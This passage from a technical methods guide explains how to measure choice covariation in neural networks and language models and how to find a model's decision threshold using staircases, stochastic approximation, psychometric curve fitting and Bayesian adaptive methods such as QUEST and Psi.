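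The table also assumes that the unit's correlation with the sum is the same at every level. Chicharro and colleagues tested this with Britten and colleagues' recordings from area MT. Single neurons gave very noisy estimates at uneven splits. With 30 trials and a 90% split, for example, only about three trials end in the rarer choice, and the standard error of the choice probability is 0.18. Chicharro and colleagues therefore grouped similar levels and averaged over the 107 neurons with enough data. Among the 74 neurons with an average choice probability above 0.5, choice probability rose as the split became more uneven (p = 0.0006), as the model predicts. The model predicts a fall for the other 33, but their change was not significant (p = 0.26), perhaps because there were fewer of them and their choice probabilities were closer to 0.5.

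The rise was larger than the formula predicts, and it was greater when the dots moved in the neuron's preferred direction. In a smaller group of neurons, choice probabilities rose in that direction and fell in the opposite one. Chicharro and colleagues attribute this to shared gain, a factor that scales the responses of many neurons up or down together from trial to trial. Consistent with this, neurons in this group with more gain variability tended to have steeper profiles (r = 0.58), but the average slope that the gain model predicted was more than ten times too large.

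Networks could behave similarly if an irrelevant detail such as overall brightness scaled many features at once. A feature's covariation might then differ between a 90% split and the threshold, and extra trials would not remove the difference. This is a better reason to stay near the threshold than the modest number of extra trials needed away from it.

### Pooling inputs with different splits

An experiment may use many families of exemplars, such as forty separately titrated questions. The model will choose a given option 40% of the time in some families and 65% in others, and a feature's average activity will differ between families for reasons unrelated to the choice. Researchers usually correct for this by standardising the activity within each family by its mean and standard deviation, as Britten and colleagues did within each level. Kang and Maunsell (2012), in *Potential confounds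 in estimating trial-to-trial correlations between neuronal response and behavior*, found that this correction underestimates choice probability if the choices are unevenly split.

The trouble is that the more common choice pulls the family's mean towards itself. Consider a unit that is always 1 higher on "right" trials than on "left" trials, and two families of 100 trials each:

| | Family 1 | Family 2 |
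|---|---|---|
| "Right" trials | 90, mean activity 6 | 10, mean activity 9 |
| "Left" trials | 10, mean activity 5 | 90, mean activity 8 |
| Family mean | 5.9 | 8.1 |
| "Right" trials after subtraction | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| "Left" trials after subtraction | −0.9 | −0.1 |

In the pooled data, the "right" trials average +0.18 and the "left" trials −0.18. The difference is therefore 0.36, although it is exactly 1 within each family. With splits of 70% and 30% it would be 0.84, and with 60% and 40% it would be 0.96. If both families had 90% "right" choices, it would still be 1, because the bias comes from differences between the splits.

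Kang and Maunsell's correction is to subtract the midpoint between the two choice means, 5.5 and 8.5 in this example, so that "right" trials average +0.5 and "left" trials −0.5 in both families. The divisor changes too. It becomes the standard deviation the family would have if both choices were equally frequent:

$$\tilde\sigma^2=\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{2}+\frac{(m_A-m_B)^2}{4}$$

where m_A and m_B are the mean activities for the two choices and σ_A and σ_B their standard deviations.

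The same problem arises in machine learning. *Robust, automated sleep scoring by a compact neural network* reports that ordinary standardisation distorted a classifier's estimates of the time spent in each sleep stage when the balance of stages varied. The average distance between the true and estimated shares was 0.25 with ordinary standardisation and 0.04 with a version that allows for the balance.

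The corrected method still gives too much influence to lopsided families. Chicharro and colleagues show that it is approximately equivalent to computing a choice probability for each level and taking a weighted average. If the two choices are equally common overall, the weights depend only on the number of trials. A family split 45 to 5 then counts as much as one split 25 to 25, although the variance of its estimate is 2.8 times as large. If the true covariation is the same in every family, a more precise result comes from weights proportional to Np(1 − p), which is 4.5 for the first family and 12.5 for the second.

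The simplest safe procedure is to average the per-family estimates with these weights. A linear regression of activity on choice, with a separate intercept for each family, applies the same weights automatically to the differences between means. Families with almost no trials of one choice are best left out. Chicharro and colleagues required at least 15 trials at each level and at least four of each choice.

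### Covariation also reflects the other features

More trials make an estimate of covariation more precise without making it a better measure of what the decision uses. In Haefner's formula, the covariance of unit *i* with the weighted sum is entry *i* of the vector Cw. The unit's own weight appears in only one term of that entry, and in a large network the terms from the other units can easily dominate.

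In the earlier example of noise added inside a network, each of the 1,000 equally weighted features has a choice probability of about 0.514 if the features vary independently. If every pair instead has a correlation of 0.15, each feature's choice probability rises to about 0.67, even though the weights are unchanged and removing one feature matters as little as before. About 45 trials would then put a feature's choice probability two standard errors above 0.5, compared with about 6,800 for independent features.

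A correlation of 0.15 is realistic for neurons. *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas* cites measurements of 0.15 to 0.18 during a motion task. But most choice probabilities in MT are far below 0.67, which suggests a different kind of decision. Haefner also considers a decision that subtracts the average activity of one large pool of neurons from that of another. A correlation shared by all the neurons cancels out in the subtraction, so all that matters is how much the correlation within pools differs from the correlation between them. If the variances are equal, a difference of about 0.025 is enough for a choice probability of 0.55.

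The two influences have been hard to separate in animal experiments. *Interneuronal correlations at longer time scales predict decision signals* reports recordings from monkeys that judged which way an ambiguous cylinder was rotating. Across 39 recording sites, choice probabilities tended to be higher where neurons were more strongly correlated with each other (r = 0.43), but also where they were more strongly tuned to the rotation (r = 0.65). In *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements*, Gu, Angelaki and DeAngelis (2014) simulated neurons that respond to self-motion and found that correlated noise and selective use of certain neurons could each account for the same unusual pattern of choice probabilities.

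In principle, a researcher who knows C can undo its effect. The differences between the choice-sorted means, divided by a common factor, are the entries of Cw, so multiplying them by the inverse of C recovers the weights up to scale:

$$w\propto C^{-1}\Delta$$

If two units each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5, but the decision uses only the first, their differences are in the ratio 1 to 0.5. Multiplying by C⁻¹ changes the ratio to 1 to 0, which correctly gives the second unit no weight.

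Networks suit this calculation better than brains do, because a researcher can record every unit in a layer at once. It still needs far more data than you would expect from the table. With 4,000 units, an estimate of C from fewer than 4,000 trials cannot be inverted, and even with more trials, nearly identical units make the recovered weights unstable. The calculation also assumes that the decision is a weighted sum. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* instead combines choice covariation with the effects of inactivating whole groups of neurons. In a network, a researcher could similarly use covariation to choose a group of correlated features, then change those features separately and together.

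## How does a staircase find the threshold from choices alone?

A staircase changes the input level after every choice. If the model chooses option A, the next input contains slightly less evidence for A, and if it chooses B, slightly more. The level moves towards the threshold, where the model chooses both options equally often, and then fluctuates around it. The researcher needs only the choices, not the logits or the shape of the psychometric function, so the method also works on a commercial model that returns nothing but text.

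Staircases were used early on to test explosives. *Adaptive Psychophysical Procedures* (Treutwein, 1995) recounts that Dixon and Mood worked out the statistics in 1948 for experiments that dropped a weight on samples from different heights, and that they noted the method would suit psychophysics too. Bayesian methods now compete with staircases, but according to Chopin (2026), many clinical and perception researchers still rely on staircases or other long-established procedures.

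### The simple up-down rule

The standard description is by Levitt (1971), in *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*. The simple rule goes as follows:

1. Choose a starting level, ideally the best guess at the threshold, and a step size δ.
2. Show an input at the current level and record the choice.
3. After an A, lower the level by δ. After a B, raise it by δ.
4. Continue until the direction has changed at least six or eight times. Each change of direction is a reversal.
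5. Average the levels at which the reversals occurred, using equal numbers of peaks and valleys.

In symbols, with Y = 1 for an A and Y = 0 for a B, the level on the next trial is

$$x_{n+1}=x_n-\delta\,(2Y_n-1)$$

Take the series of shapes that runs from a square at a mixing level α of 0 to a circle at 1, and let "round" be option A. An invented run of twelve trials, with a start at 0.70 and steps of 0.10, might look like this:

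| Trial | α | Choice | Next move | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | round | down | |
| 2 | 0.60 | round | down | |
| 3 | 0.50 | round | down | |
| 4 | 0.40 | angular | up | valley |
| 5 | 0.50 | round | down | peak |
| 6 | 0.40 | round | down | |
| 7 | 0.30 | angular | up | valley |
| 8 | 0.40 | round | down | peak |
| 9 | 0.30 | angular | up | valley |
| 10 | 0.40 | angular | up | |
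| 11 | 0.50 | round | down | peak |
| 12 | 0.40 | round | down | |

The six reversals lie at 0.40, 0.50, 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.50, and their mean, 0.40, is the estimated threshold. Averaging all twelve levels would give 0.45, because that average would include the descent from 0.70. At 0.40, the model answered "round" three times and "angular" twice, the kind of inconsistency that exemplar noise produces.

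### Why the level settles at an even split

At level x the staircase moves down by a step δ with probability P(A | x) and up by δ otherwise, so its average movement is δ(1 − 2P(A | x)). This average is negative above the threshold, positive below it and zero at the threshold, where the two choices are equally likely. The level therefore follows a random walk that drifts towards the threshold. It never settles there, because each choice still moves it one step up or down.

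How far the level strays from the threshold depends on the step size δ and the slope β. Near the threshold of a logistic curve, the pull toward the threshold removes about βδ/2 of the remaining distance on each trial, while each step adds δ² to the variance. These effects balance when the variance of the level is about δ/β. For Gemma 3 on the contrast task, where β is 22.1, steps of 0.02 would give a standard deviation of about 0.03. Most trials would fall at levels where the model picks either option 30% to 70% of the time.

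Smaller steps keep the level closer to the threshold but take longer to reach it. From a contrast difference of +0.40, it would take about twenty steps of 0.02 to come down to about zero. Dixon and Mood put the best fixed step between 0.5 and 2.4 standard deviations of the underlying normal curve, which is about 0.4 to 1.8 times the distance between the 25% and 75% points. If the researcher knows little about the curve, Levitt recommends starting with large steps and halving them after the first, third, seventh and fifteenth runs. A run is a sequence of moves in one direction.

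Steps that are too large can also give a wrong estimate that looks stable. Qwen's threshold on the shape task is 0.73, and its fitted curve rises from 25% to 75% "round" answers over only 0.021. With levels 0.10 apart (0.1, 0.2 and so on), Qwen would answer "angular" nearly every time at 0.70 and "round" nearly every time at 0.80. The staircase would alternate between those two levels and estimate the threshold at 0.75, where the curve predicts "round" almost 90% of the time.

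### Aiming at other splits

The simple rule can only aim at 50%. To reach a different share p of A choices, Kaernbach (1991), in *Simple adaptive testing with the weighted up-down method*, made the upward and downward steps unequal. At the target, the staircase moves down by S_down with probability p and up by S_up with probability 1 − p. Its average movement is zero when

$$p\,S_{\text{down}}=(1-p)\,S_{\text{up}}$$

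For a target of 75%, the upward step must be three times the downward one. Kaernbach's worked rule, one step down after a correct answer and three up after an error, is right, but the equation printed in the paper swaps the labels for the two steps, and Treutwein's review repeats the swap.

With p = 0.5, the two steps are equal and the rule becomes the simple staircase. For choice covariation, other targets are useful mainly for finding how far the level can be from the threshold. A staircase with an upward step of 7 units and a downward step of 3 settles near 70% A choices, and one with the step sizes swapped settles near 30%. Between the two levels where these staircases settle, uneven choices require few extra trials.

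Levitt's approach keeps the steps equal and changes what triggers them. In the two-down-one-up rule, the level goes down only after two A choices in a row at the same level, and goes up after any B. If the model chooses A with probability p, a downward move follows with probability p², and an upward move with probability (1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 1 − p². The two are equally likely when

$$p^2=0.5,\qquad p=\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.707$$

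Requiring three A choices in a row gives p³ = 0.5, so the target is 79.4%. Swapping A and B in the two-down-one-up rule gives a target of 29.3%.

The distance between two such targets also gives an estimate of the slope. Levitt played recorded speech to five listeners through headphones and asked whether the voice came from the left or the right. The input level was the delay between the ears. The distance between the 70.7% and 29.3% points gave an average standard deviation of 13.9 microseconds for the underlying curve, close to the 13.5 microseconds from a more widely spaced pair at 84.1% and 15.9%.

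A single staircase at 50% measures the slope poorly because it places few trials away from the threshold. *The Random Step Method for Measuring the Point of Subjective Equality* (2023) simulated this with 10,000 runs of 100 trials at each of three noise levels. The simple staircase located the threshold precisely, particularly when noise was low, but its slope estimates were scattered. At higher noise, some runs also gave no usable error estimate for the threshold. The paper proposes a variant that moves in the same direction as the simple rule but jumps to a random level on that side, which spreads trials over the whole range.

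### Why rules that track correct answers miss the threshold

Most textbook staircases respond to whether an answer is correct. This suits experiments that measure how small a difference an observer can detect. The experimenter varies the size of the difference, places the stronger stimulus on the left or right at random, and makes the task harder after correct answers. Guessing gives 50% correct, so the usual target is between 70% and 80%.

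If an unbiased model does the contrast task under the two-down-one-up rule, the staircase settles at a strength s where 70.7% of answers are correct. The model then chooses "right" on 70.7% of pictures at Δ = +s and on 29.3% at Δ = −s. The choices split evenly over all trials, but not at either level. Pooling the two levels would bring back the problem of the input driving both the feature and the choice.

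Analysing the levels separately solves that problem for an unbiased model, since a split this close to even needs few extra trials. With a biased model, one of the levels can be nearly useless. Gemma 4, whose threshold on this task is −0.043, would reach 70.7% correct at a strength of about 0.038. By its fitted curve, it would then choose "right" on about 99% of the pictures where the right patch has more contrast and about 58% of the pictures where the left patch has more.

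Replacing two-down-one-up with the simple rule doesn't help if the rule still counts correct answers. Accuracy exceeds 50% at any strength above zero, so the staircase keeps lowering the strength until the patches have equal contrast. At that point Gemma 4 still chooses "right" 92% of the time. Counting correct answers also doesn't work for a shape halfway between a square and a circle, because neither answer is correct.

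A staircase can find the threshold from choices alone if its level is signed, running from strong evidence for B to strong evidence for A, and moves according to which option the model chose. Computer simulations in *Using the standard staircase to measure the point of subjective equality* (1995) support using the simple staircase for this purpose.

### Steps that shrink

A fixed step forces a compromise between arriving quickly and staying close. Stochastic approximation, which Robbins and Monro introduced in 1951, avoids it by shrinking the step as the run goes on:

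$$x_{n+1}=x_n-\frac{c}{n}\,(Y_n-0.5)$$

The step on trial n is c/(2n). With c = 0.4, the steps are 0.20, 0.10, 0.067, 0.05 and so on. The sum of these steps grows without limit, so the level can in principle reach the threshold from any starting point. The sum of their squares is finite, so the random movements die out. Robbins and Monro proved that the level converges to the threshold if the psychometric function rises steadily. Under this rule, the last level can serve as the estimate.

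The constant c should ideally be 1 divided by the steepness of the curve at the threshold. For a logistic curve this is 4/β, or about 1.8 times the distance between the 25% and 75% points. (Levitt gives half this value because his constant describes the whole step, and in the formula above Y − 0.5 already halves it.) If c is g times the ideal value, the variance of the estimate after many trials is larger than the minimum by a factor of

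$$\frac{g^2}{2g-1}$$

At g = 2 this is 4/3, a 25% loss in efficiency. At g = 1/2 the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined, which agrees with Levitt's statement that halving the ideal first step loses close to 100% of the efficiency. He advises choosing the larger step when in doubt.

By the variance formula in Treutwein's review, the standard error after n trials approaches 2/(β√n) with the ideal c. Two standard errors on either side of the threshold then fit within the 30–70% range after about 22 trials, whatever the slope. This figure is optimistic because it depends on a good start and a c matched to the slope, which the researcher may not know.

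A small c is risky because the steps can become tiny before the level gets near the threshold. Suppose c is 0.1 and the starting level is 0.6 too high. Even if the model answers A every time, the level needs about 91,000 trials to reach the threshold.

Kesten's accelerated version, from 1958, shrinks the step only at reversals. The first two trials follow the original formula, and after that

$$x_{n+1}=x_n-\frac{c}{2+m}\,(Y_n-0.5)$$

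where m is the number of reversals so far. As long as the model keeps giving the same answer, the step stays the same. The journey of 0.6 with c = 0.1 now takes 23 trials.

*Small-sample characterization of stochastic approximation staircases in forced-choice adaptive threshold estimation* (2007) tested such staircases in simulations of short experiments. They converged accurately whatever the spread of the psychometric function, provided that the experimenter used the accelerated version, started clearly above the threshold and made the first step large. They also worked for targets far from the middle of the curve and outperformed classical staircases with fixed steps. The simulated tasks had correct answers, and in such tasks starting above the threshold matters because answers well below it are guesses. When the target is an even split between two options, answers are clear at both ends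 of the series, so the staircase can start at either end.

In *Efficient Adaptive Speech Reception Threshold Measurements Using Stochastic Approximation Algorithms*, Dingemanse and Goedegebure (2020) simulated listeners, including cochlear implant users, repeating sentences in background noise. They looked for the noise level at which listeners repeat half the words correctly. This is closer to the situation with exemplars, because every trial uses a new sentence and some sentences are harder than others. Four versions of stochastic approximation estimated the level with less scatter than the procedures that clinics use, but reliable results for implant users required at least 20 sentences.

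Their work also identifies two weaknesses. An unusual answer early in the run moves the level by a large step, and the later, smaller steps may not make up for it. The method also became unreliable for simulated implant users who understood less than 70% of the words even without noise. A model's lapses cause a similar problem if they all go to one option. For example, if a model answers B on 30% of trials regardless of the input, it reaches an even split only where it would otherwise choose A 71% of the time. Lapses that divide equally between the options don't move the threshold.

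In *Usual settings for the transformed up-down procedure*, Protopapas describes a safeguard against steps that have become too small. When a participant gave too many identical answers in a row, his procedure subtracted one from the count of reversals, which made the step larger again.

### Running a staircase on a model

With a model, the most important change is to draw a new exemplar for every trial. If the researcher reuses the same noise patches and changes only their contrast, the staircase finds the contrast at which one picture's logit difference crosses zero. That may differ noticeably from the contrast at which the model's choices split evenly across the whole family of pictures. Bisection on the logit difference finds the threshold for a single picture faster than a staircase does.

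A researcher can also run many exemplars in parallel and set Y in the stochastic approximation formula to the share of A choices in the batch, instead of a single 0 or 1. Dingemanse and Goedegebure used the share of correct words in each sentence as Y. They count a sentence as only about two independent words, because its words help the listener guess one another. Exemplars with independently drawn details don't have this overlap, so a batch of 16 gives 16 independent choices.

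A second staircase, started from the opposite end of the series, is worth running. In *Toward a new computer-based and easy-to-use tool for the objective measurement*, people compared the sizes of two stimuli. One staircase began with a ratio of 2 and the other with 1/2, each step changed the ratio by about 6%, and the block ended only after at least 12 reversals. Experimenters mix such staircases at random partly to keep people from guessing what comes next. With a model, the second staircase serves as a check on the first. If the two estimates disagree by more than their sampling error, the runs may have been too short to escape their starting points, or the psychometric function may cross 50% more than once. The only assumption Levitt considers essential is that the share of A choices rises steadily with the level, but nothing guarantees this along an arbitrary path between two photographs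 or prompts.

Each trial should be a separate call with an empty conversation history. If earlier trials stay in the context, the model reads its previous answers and may repeat or avoid them. Levitt describes a test for this effect that runs two staircases with the same rule, one on the trials that follow an A and the other on the trials that follow a B. If their estimates differ, the previous answer matters. For one listener detecting a faint tone, the estimates differed by about 1 decibel. A researcher who has to keep the history, for instance to study a model in a long conversation, could use the same test.

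When each trial is a fresh call, a model with fixed weights does not tire, learn the task or work out the rule, as a person might. Levitt recommends shrinking steps only if the psychometric function does not change during the experiment, because a staircase with tiny steps cannot follow a drifting threshold. Models meet this condition better than people do, unless the provider changes the model during the run.

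If a feature of the prompt shifts the threshold, each version of that feature needs its own staircase. For example, if a model is biased toward one answer letter in the contrast task, a staircase that mixes both letter assignments might settle where the model answers "right" 80% of the time under one assignment and 20% under the other. Running a separate staircase for each assignment brings the model's answers to an even split under both.

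After the staircase finishes, the researcher should fix the level, check the split on about 50 new exemplars, and collect the trials for choice covariation at that level. The staircase's own trials are less suitable because they come from different levels.

### Response bias

An observer may report a signal often because they see it well or because they say "yes" readily. Signal detection theory separates the two. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well an observer distinguishes signal from no signal, and the criterion is how much evidence they require before saying "yes".

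Tarasi, Covelli and colleagues (2026), in *A novel bias-free approach for robust perceptual threshold estimation*, argue that classical staircases confuse the two. They asked 74 people whether a briefly flashed checkerboard contained grey circles, and analysed the data from 69 of them. In the classical two-down-one-up staircase, every checkerboard contained circles, so the procedure recorded only hits and misses. In the version they call bias-free, half the checkerboards were empty, and the contrast changed after every ten trials according to the average of the hit rate and the rate of correct "no" answers. Both staircases aimed at about 70% correct.

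Participants then did a new test at each estimated contrast, with circles on half the trials. They were correct on 84% of trials at the classical staircase's contrast and 71% at the bias-free staircase's contrast. Average d′ was 2.57 and 1.50 respectively, against a target of 1.46. The classical staircase's contrast was too high because most participants were reluctant to say "yes", so they needed a higher contrast to reach the required hit rate. A control experiment with 25 other people ruled out the grouping into blocks of ten as the cause of the difference.

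However, part of the gap follows from the definitions. Participants said "yes" to 8% of the empty checkerboards in the test at the classical contrast. With 8% false alarms, a hit rate of 70.7% corresponds to 81% correct, so a classical staircase that reached its target exactly would have given an accuracy 11 points above 70%. The study therefore shows mainly that a hit rate is a poor substitute for sensitivity, which matters when comparing how well different observers or models detect something.

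For choice covariation, the aim is instead to find the level where the model chooses each option half the time. In the small model of the logit difference used earlier, sensitivity depends on k/σ, while a constant bias moves only the threshold μ. A staircase that tracks the model's choices adjusts the level until the evidence offsets the bias. Two models with the same sensitivity and opposite biases therefore end up at different levels, but both choose each option half the time. Because the bias is constant, it does not make any feature covary with the choice.

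Correcting for bias would defeat the purpose. Tarasi and colleagues list combinations of hits and false alarms that all give 70% accuracy, with hit rates from 40% to 100%. An observer held at 70% accuracy could therefore say "yes" to every checkerboard with circles. In their test at the bias-free contrast, participants reported circles on 52% of the checkerboards that had them. That split was nearly even only because this group happened to be cautious.

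Bias makes the threshold ambiguous. A model that splits its choices evenly at +0.08 in the size task may underestimate the lower circle's size, or it may be biased toward answering ABOVE. García-Pérez (2019), in *Dos and don'ts of psychophysical methods for interpretability of psychometric functions*, finds that some methods and response formats cannot separate the components of observed performance. A strong enough bias can also leave a series without a threshold. The staircase then runs to one end and stays there, and the researcher needs a series with stronger evidence for the option the model rarely chooses.

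## How do curve fitting and Bayesian methods find the threshold?

A researcher can also choose the input levels in advance, show the model many exemplars at each one, fit a curve to its choices and read the threshold off the curve. Psychologists call this the method of constant stimuli, one of the methods with which Gustav Fechner founded psychophysics in 1860. Bayesian methods refit the curve after every choice and use it to pick the next level. They adapt as a staircase does, but they use all the choices made so far.

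### Fixed levels and a fitted curve

According to Treutwein, the main drawback of fixed levels is that many trials fall far from the threshold, where they provide little information about it. This matters less with a model than with a person, because the levels do not depend on earlier answers, so a researcher can send all the calls at once.

The usual curve for two options is

$$P(A\mid x)=\lambda+\frac{1-2\lambda}{1+e^{-\beta(x-x_0)}}$$

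where x₀ is the threshold (μ in the earlier formulas) and β sets the slope. The lapse rate λ keeps the curve away from 0 and 1, so that it runs from λ at one end to 1 − λ at the other. A model that picks at random on 4% of trials has λ = 0.02 in this formula, because half of its random picks go to each option. At x = x₀ the probability is one half whatever the lapse rate.

Maximum likelihood finds the curve under which the observed choices are most probable. Suppose the model chose A on aᵢ of the nᵢ exemplars at level *i*, and a candidate curve gives a probability Pᵢ there. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the probability of all the choices is

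$$\ln L=\sum_i\big[a_i\ln P_i+(n_i-a_i)\ln(1-P_i)\big]$$

and a program adjusts x₀, β and possibly λ until this sum is as large as it can be. If the model chose A on 14 of 20 exemplars at some level, a curve that passes through 70% there makes the result 5.2 times as probable as a curve that passes through 50%. To see how uncertain the estimates are, a researcher can resample the choices, refit the curve and look at the spread. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) does this 1,000 times with simulated choices at 19 evenly spaced levels.

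A grid that is too coarse leaves the slope undetermined. Levels 0.1 apart are too coarse for Qwen's steep angular-or-round curve, as they were with the staircase. With 20 exemplars per level, Qwen would answer "angular" every time up to 0.7 and "round" every time from 0.8 in roughly four experiments out of ten. Any threshold between those levels then fits the data perfectly, and the best-fitting slope is infinite. A second, finer grid between the two levels fixes this.

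In 1981, Watt and Andrews built this remedy into a procedure called adaptive probit estimation, which Treutwein describes. Each short block of trials uses four levels centred on the current threshold estimate. The outermost levels lie 1.35 standard deviations of the fitted normal curve on either side of that estimate, where the observer would choose A on about 9% and 91% of trials. The procedure then refits the curve to the last two blocks to set the levels for the next one. This suits a model well because the researcher can send each block as a single batch of calls.

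### What a wrong lapse rate does

Treutwein notes that experimenters usually have to fix the lapse rate in advance, because the data seldom determine it. Lapses are rare and noticeable only at extreme levels. In one of his experiments, which had nine possible answers, observers made errors on 2.4% of trials far above the threshold. A model could lapse because it misinterprets the instructions for some exemplars, or because the researcher's program parses its reply incorrectly.

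A single lapse can distort a fit that assumes lapses never happen. The fitted curve for Gemma 3 on the contrast task gives "left" a probability of about 1 in 5,500 at Δ = +0.40. One stray "left" there makes the correct curve look very improbable, so a flatter curve fits better. Including a lapse rate of 0.01 in the formula would raise the probability of that answer to about 1 in 100, so it would flatten the curve much less.

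Fixing the lapse rate λ at the wrong value biases the fitted slope, even in a large experiment. Suppose the true curve has a threshold of 0.5, a slope of 20 and a lapse rate of 0.02, with equal numbers of trials at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. A fit with λ fixed at 0 gives a slope of about 14.3. If the same curve had no lapses but the fit fixed λ at 0.02, the slope would be about 23.1.

A wrong lapse rate barely changes the estimated threshold. In this example the estimate stays at 0.5 because the levels are symmetric around the true threshold. If the true threshold is 0.3, the fit without lapses estimates it at about 0.306, where the model chooses A on 53% of trials. A wrong lapse rate is therefore a minor problem for titration but a serious one for estimating how steep the curve is.

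Lapses that favour one option need a different formula. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* gives the curve separate lapse rates at the two ends, γ at the bottom and κ at the top:

$$P(A\mid x)=\gamma+(1-\gamma-\kappa)\,F(x)$$

If F is the logistic curve, its midpoint x₀ is no longer the threshold. The choices split evenly at

$$x_{1/2}=x_0+\frac1\beta\,\ln\frac{0.5-\gamma}{0.5-\kappa}$$

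The model in the earlier example answers B on 30% of trials regardless of the input, so γ is 0, κ is 0.3, and the even split lies 0.92/β above x₀. If γ or κ reaches 0.5, the curve never crosses one half.

### Exemplars that differ in difficulty

The likelihood above treats the choices at a level as independent draws with the same probability. Choices meet this condition when each comes from a new exemplar, even if some exemplars favour A far more than others. The condition fails when several choices come from the same exemplar, for instance when a researcher samples ten chains of reasoning for each question or words each question in ten ways.

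Suppose a researcher draws ten questions at one level and collects ten answers to each. Each question is equally likely to be of a type the model answers with A 90% of the time or a type it answers with A 10% of the time, so the expected share of A answers is 50%. If the 100 answers were independent, the observed share would have a standard error of 5 percentage points. The true standard error is 13 points, because the share depends mostly on how many questions of each type the researcher drew. The 100 answers therefore estimate the share only about as precisely as 15 independent answers would.

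Statisticians call this extra spread overdispersion. psignifit, a program for fitting psychometric functions that Schütt and colleagues described in 2016, allows for it by assuming that each block of trials has its own probability of A. The program treats this probability as a draw from a beta distribution whose mean is the value on the curve, P. The observed share of A choices in a block of n trials then has a variance of

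$$\frac{P(1-P)}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)\,\eta^2\big]$$

where η lies between 0 and 1, and the program estimates it together with the curve. At η = 0 this is the ordinary binomial variance. In the example, a block is the ten answers to one question and η² is 0.64, so the variance is 6.8 times the binomial value.

A researcher should therefore enter each exemplar's answers as a separate block, because adding them up first hides most of the evidence that exemplars differ. The program also lets the user choose the curve's shape and how to set its ends. For instance, *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) used a logistic curve with equal lapse rates for pictures between a duck and a rabbit.

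psignifit cannot correct for exemplars that reappear at every level. If a researcher makes all the contrast pictures from the same ten noise patterns, chance features of those patterns shift the whole curve sideways, and the points still lie neatly on it. For Gemma 3, the threshold would then have a standard error of about 0.023 however many levels the grid contains. New noise for each picture avoids the problem.

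### Updating after every choice

QUEST, which Watson and Pelli published in 1983, keeps a list of candidate thresholds with a probability for each. It assumes the slope and the lapse rate are known. After each choice, it applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each candidate's probability by the probability of that choice if the candidate were the true threshold, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. The probabilities before the choice are called the prior, and those after it are called the posterior.

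Suppose the candidates are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, all equally likely, with β = 10 and no lapses. The researcher shows an exemplar at 0.5 and the model chooses A.

| Candidate threshold | Prior | Probability of A at level 0.5 | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.244 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.167 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.090 | 0.18 |

A choice of A at 0.5 suggests that the threshold is lower, so the probability shifts towards 0.4. QUEST shows the next exemplar at the most probable candidate, which is now 0.4. If the model chooses B there, the posterior becomes 0.38, 0.38 and 0.24, and most of the shift disappears.

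Treutwein reports simulations in which the mean of the posterior gave less biased and more reliable thresholds than its peak. After the first choice in the example, the mean is 0.47. The starting prior also affects which levels are tested. Best PEST, a similar method from around 1980, has no prior and always moves to the threshold that makes the choices so far most probable. After a first A it jumps to the lowest level available, and after a first B to the highest. A prior that favours plausible thresholds prevents these jumps, but it must be flat enough for the data to outweigh it.

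A wrong lapse rate distorts the estimate more here than in a fit to a large grid, because one stray choice can outweigh several good ones. In the earlier example with three equally likely candidates, if the model answers B at level 0.9, the probability that the threshold is 0.6 rises from 0.33 to 0.66 with λ = 0, but only to 0.51 with λ = 0.02. The assumed slope also affects how far each choice moves the probabilities, so the posterior is strictly correct only if the assumed curve matches the model's real one.

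The posterior can also determine when to stop testing. A fixed number of trials cannot guarantee a given precision when the slope is uncertain, so Treutwein prefers to stop once the posterior is narrow enough. For choice covariation, that can be when the threshold very probably lies within 0.85/β of the chosen level. If it does, and there are no lapses, the model's split at that level is between 30% and 70%.

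### Choosing the most informative level

Bruin, Kosinka and Tursun (2024), in *NEST*, trace how later methods changed the choice of level. The Psi method, by Kontsevich and Tyler (1999), replaces the most probable threshold with the level from which the researcher can expect to learn most. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

$$H=-\sum_j p_j\log_2 p_j$$

where p_j is the probability of candidate *j*. Three equally likely candidates have an entropy of 1.585 bits, and a certain answer has an entropy of 0. For each level it might show next, the program works out the posterior after an A and after a B, calculates the entropy of both, and averages them according to how likely each choice is. It then shows the level with the lowest average.

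In the example with three candidates, showing level 0.5 lowers the entropy by 0.107 bits on average, and showing level 0.4 lowers it by 0.087 bits. Level 0.8 lowers it by only 0.023 bits, because the model would almost certainly choose A at that level whichever candidate is right.

Psi can also treat the slope as unknown, in which case each candidate pairs a threshold with a slope. A trial at the threshold gives no information about the slope, because the model chooses A half the time there whatever the slope is. Trials give the most information about the slope where the model chooses A about 8% or 92% of the time. Psi therefore places some trials on either side of the threshold when the slope is more uncertain than the threshold.

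Watson's QUEST+ (2017) extends the method to more unknown parameters, more input dimensions and any number of possible responses. A researcher could, for example, count a refusal as a third response instead of discarding it. Adding parameters takes more computation, because the program keeps a probability for every combination of parameter values. With 50 values each for the threshold, the slope and two lapse rates, there are 6.25 million combinations.

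QUEST+ is designed to reduce uncertainty about all the parameters together. A variant called Psi-marginal lets the researcher choose which parameters to target and average over the rest. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026) uses Psi-marginal with the threshold and slope as targets and the lapse and guess rates as nuisance parameters. The choice of targets determines which levels are tested. In *ALINE* (2025), which trains a neural network to choose the levels, trials cluster near the estimated threshold when the targets are the threshold and slope. Titration needs the same targets, and it can let the lapse rate vary without using trials to measure it.

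### Several input dimensions and no fixed curve

All these methods assume a particular curve shape, usually one that rises steadily, but responses along a path between two photographs or prompts may not follow that shape. The assumption is also restrictive when two things vary at once, such as the size of a reward and the delay before it arrives, because the threshold is then a line across a plane instead of a single level.

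Gaussian-process methods, which Song and colleagues and Gardner and colleagues introduced to psychophysics in 2015, assume only that similar inputs yield similar choices. In a common version, the probability of A is

$$P(A\mid x)=\Phi\big(f(x)\big)$$

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution and f is an unknown smooth function. The threshold lies wherever f is zero. Before any data, the values of f at two inputs x and x′ have a covariance given by a kernel, for instance

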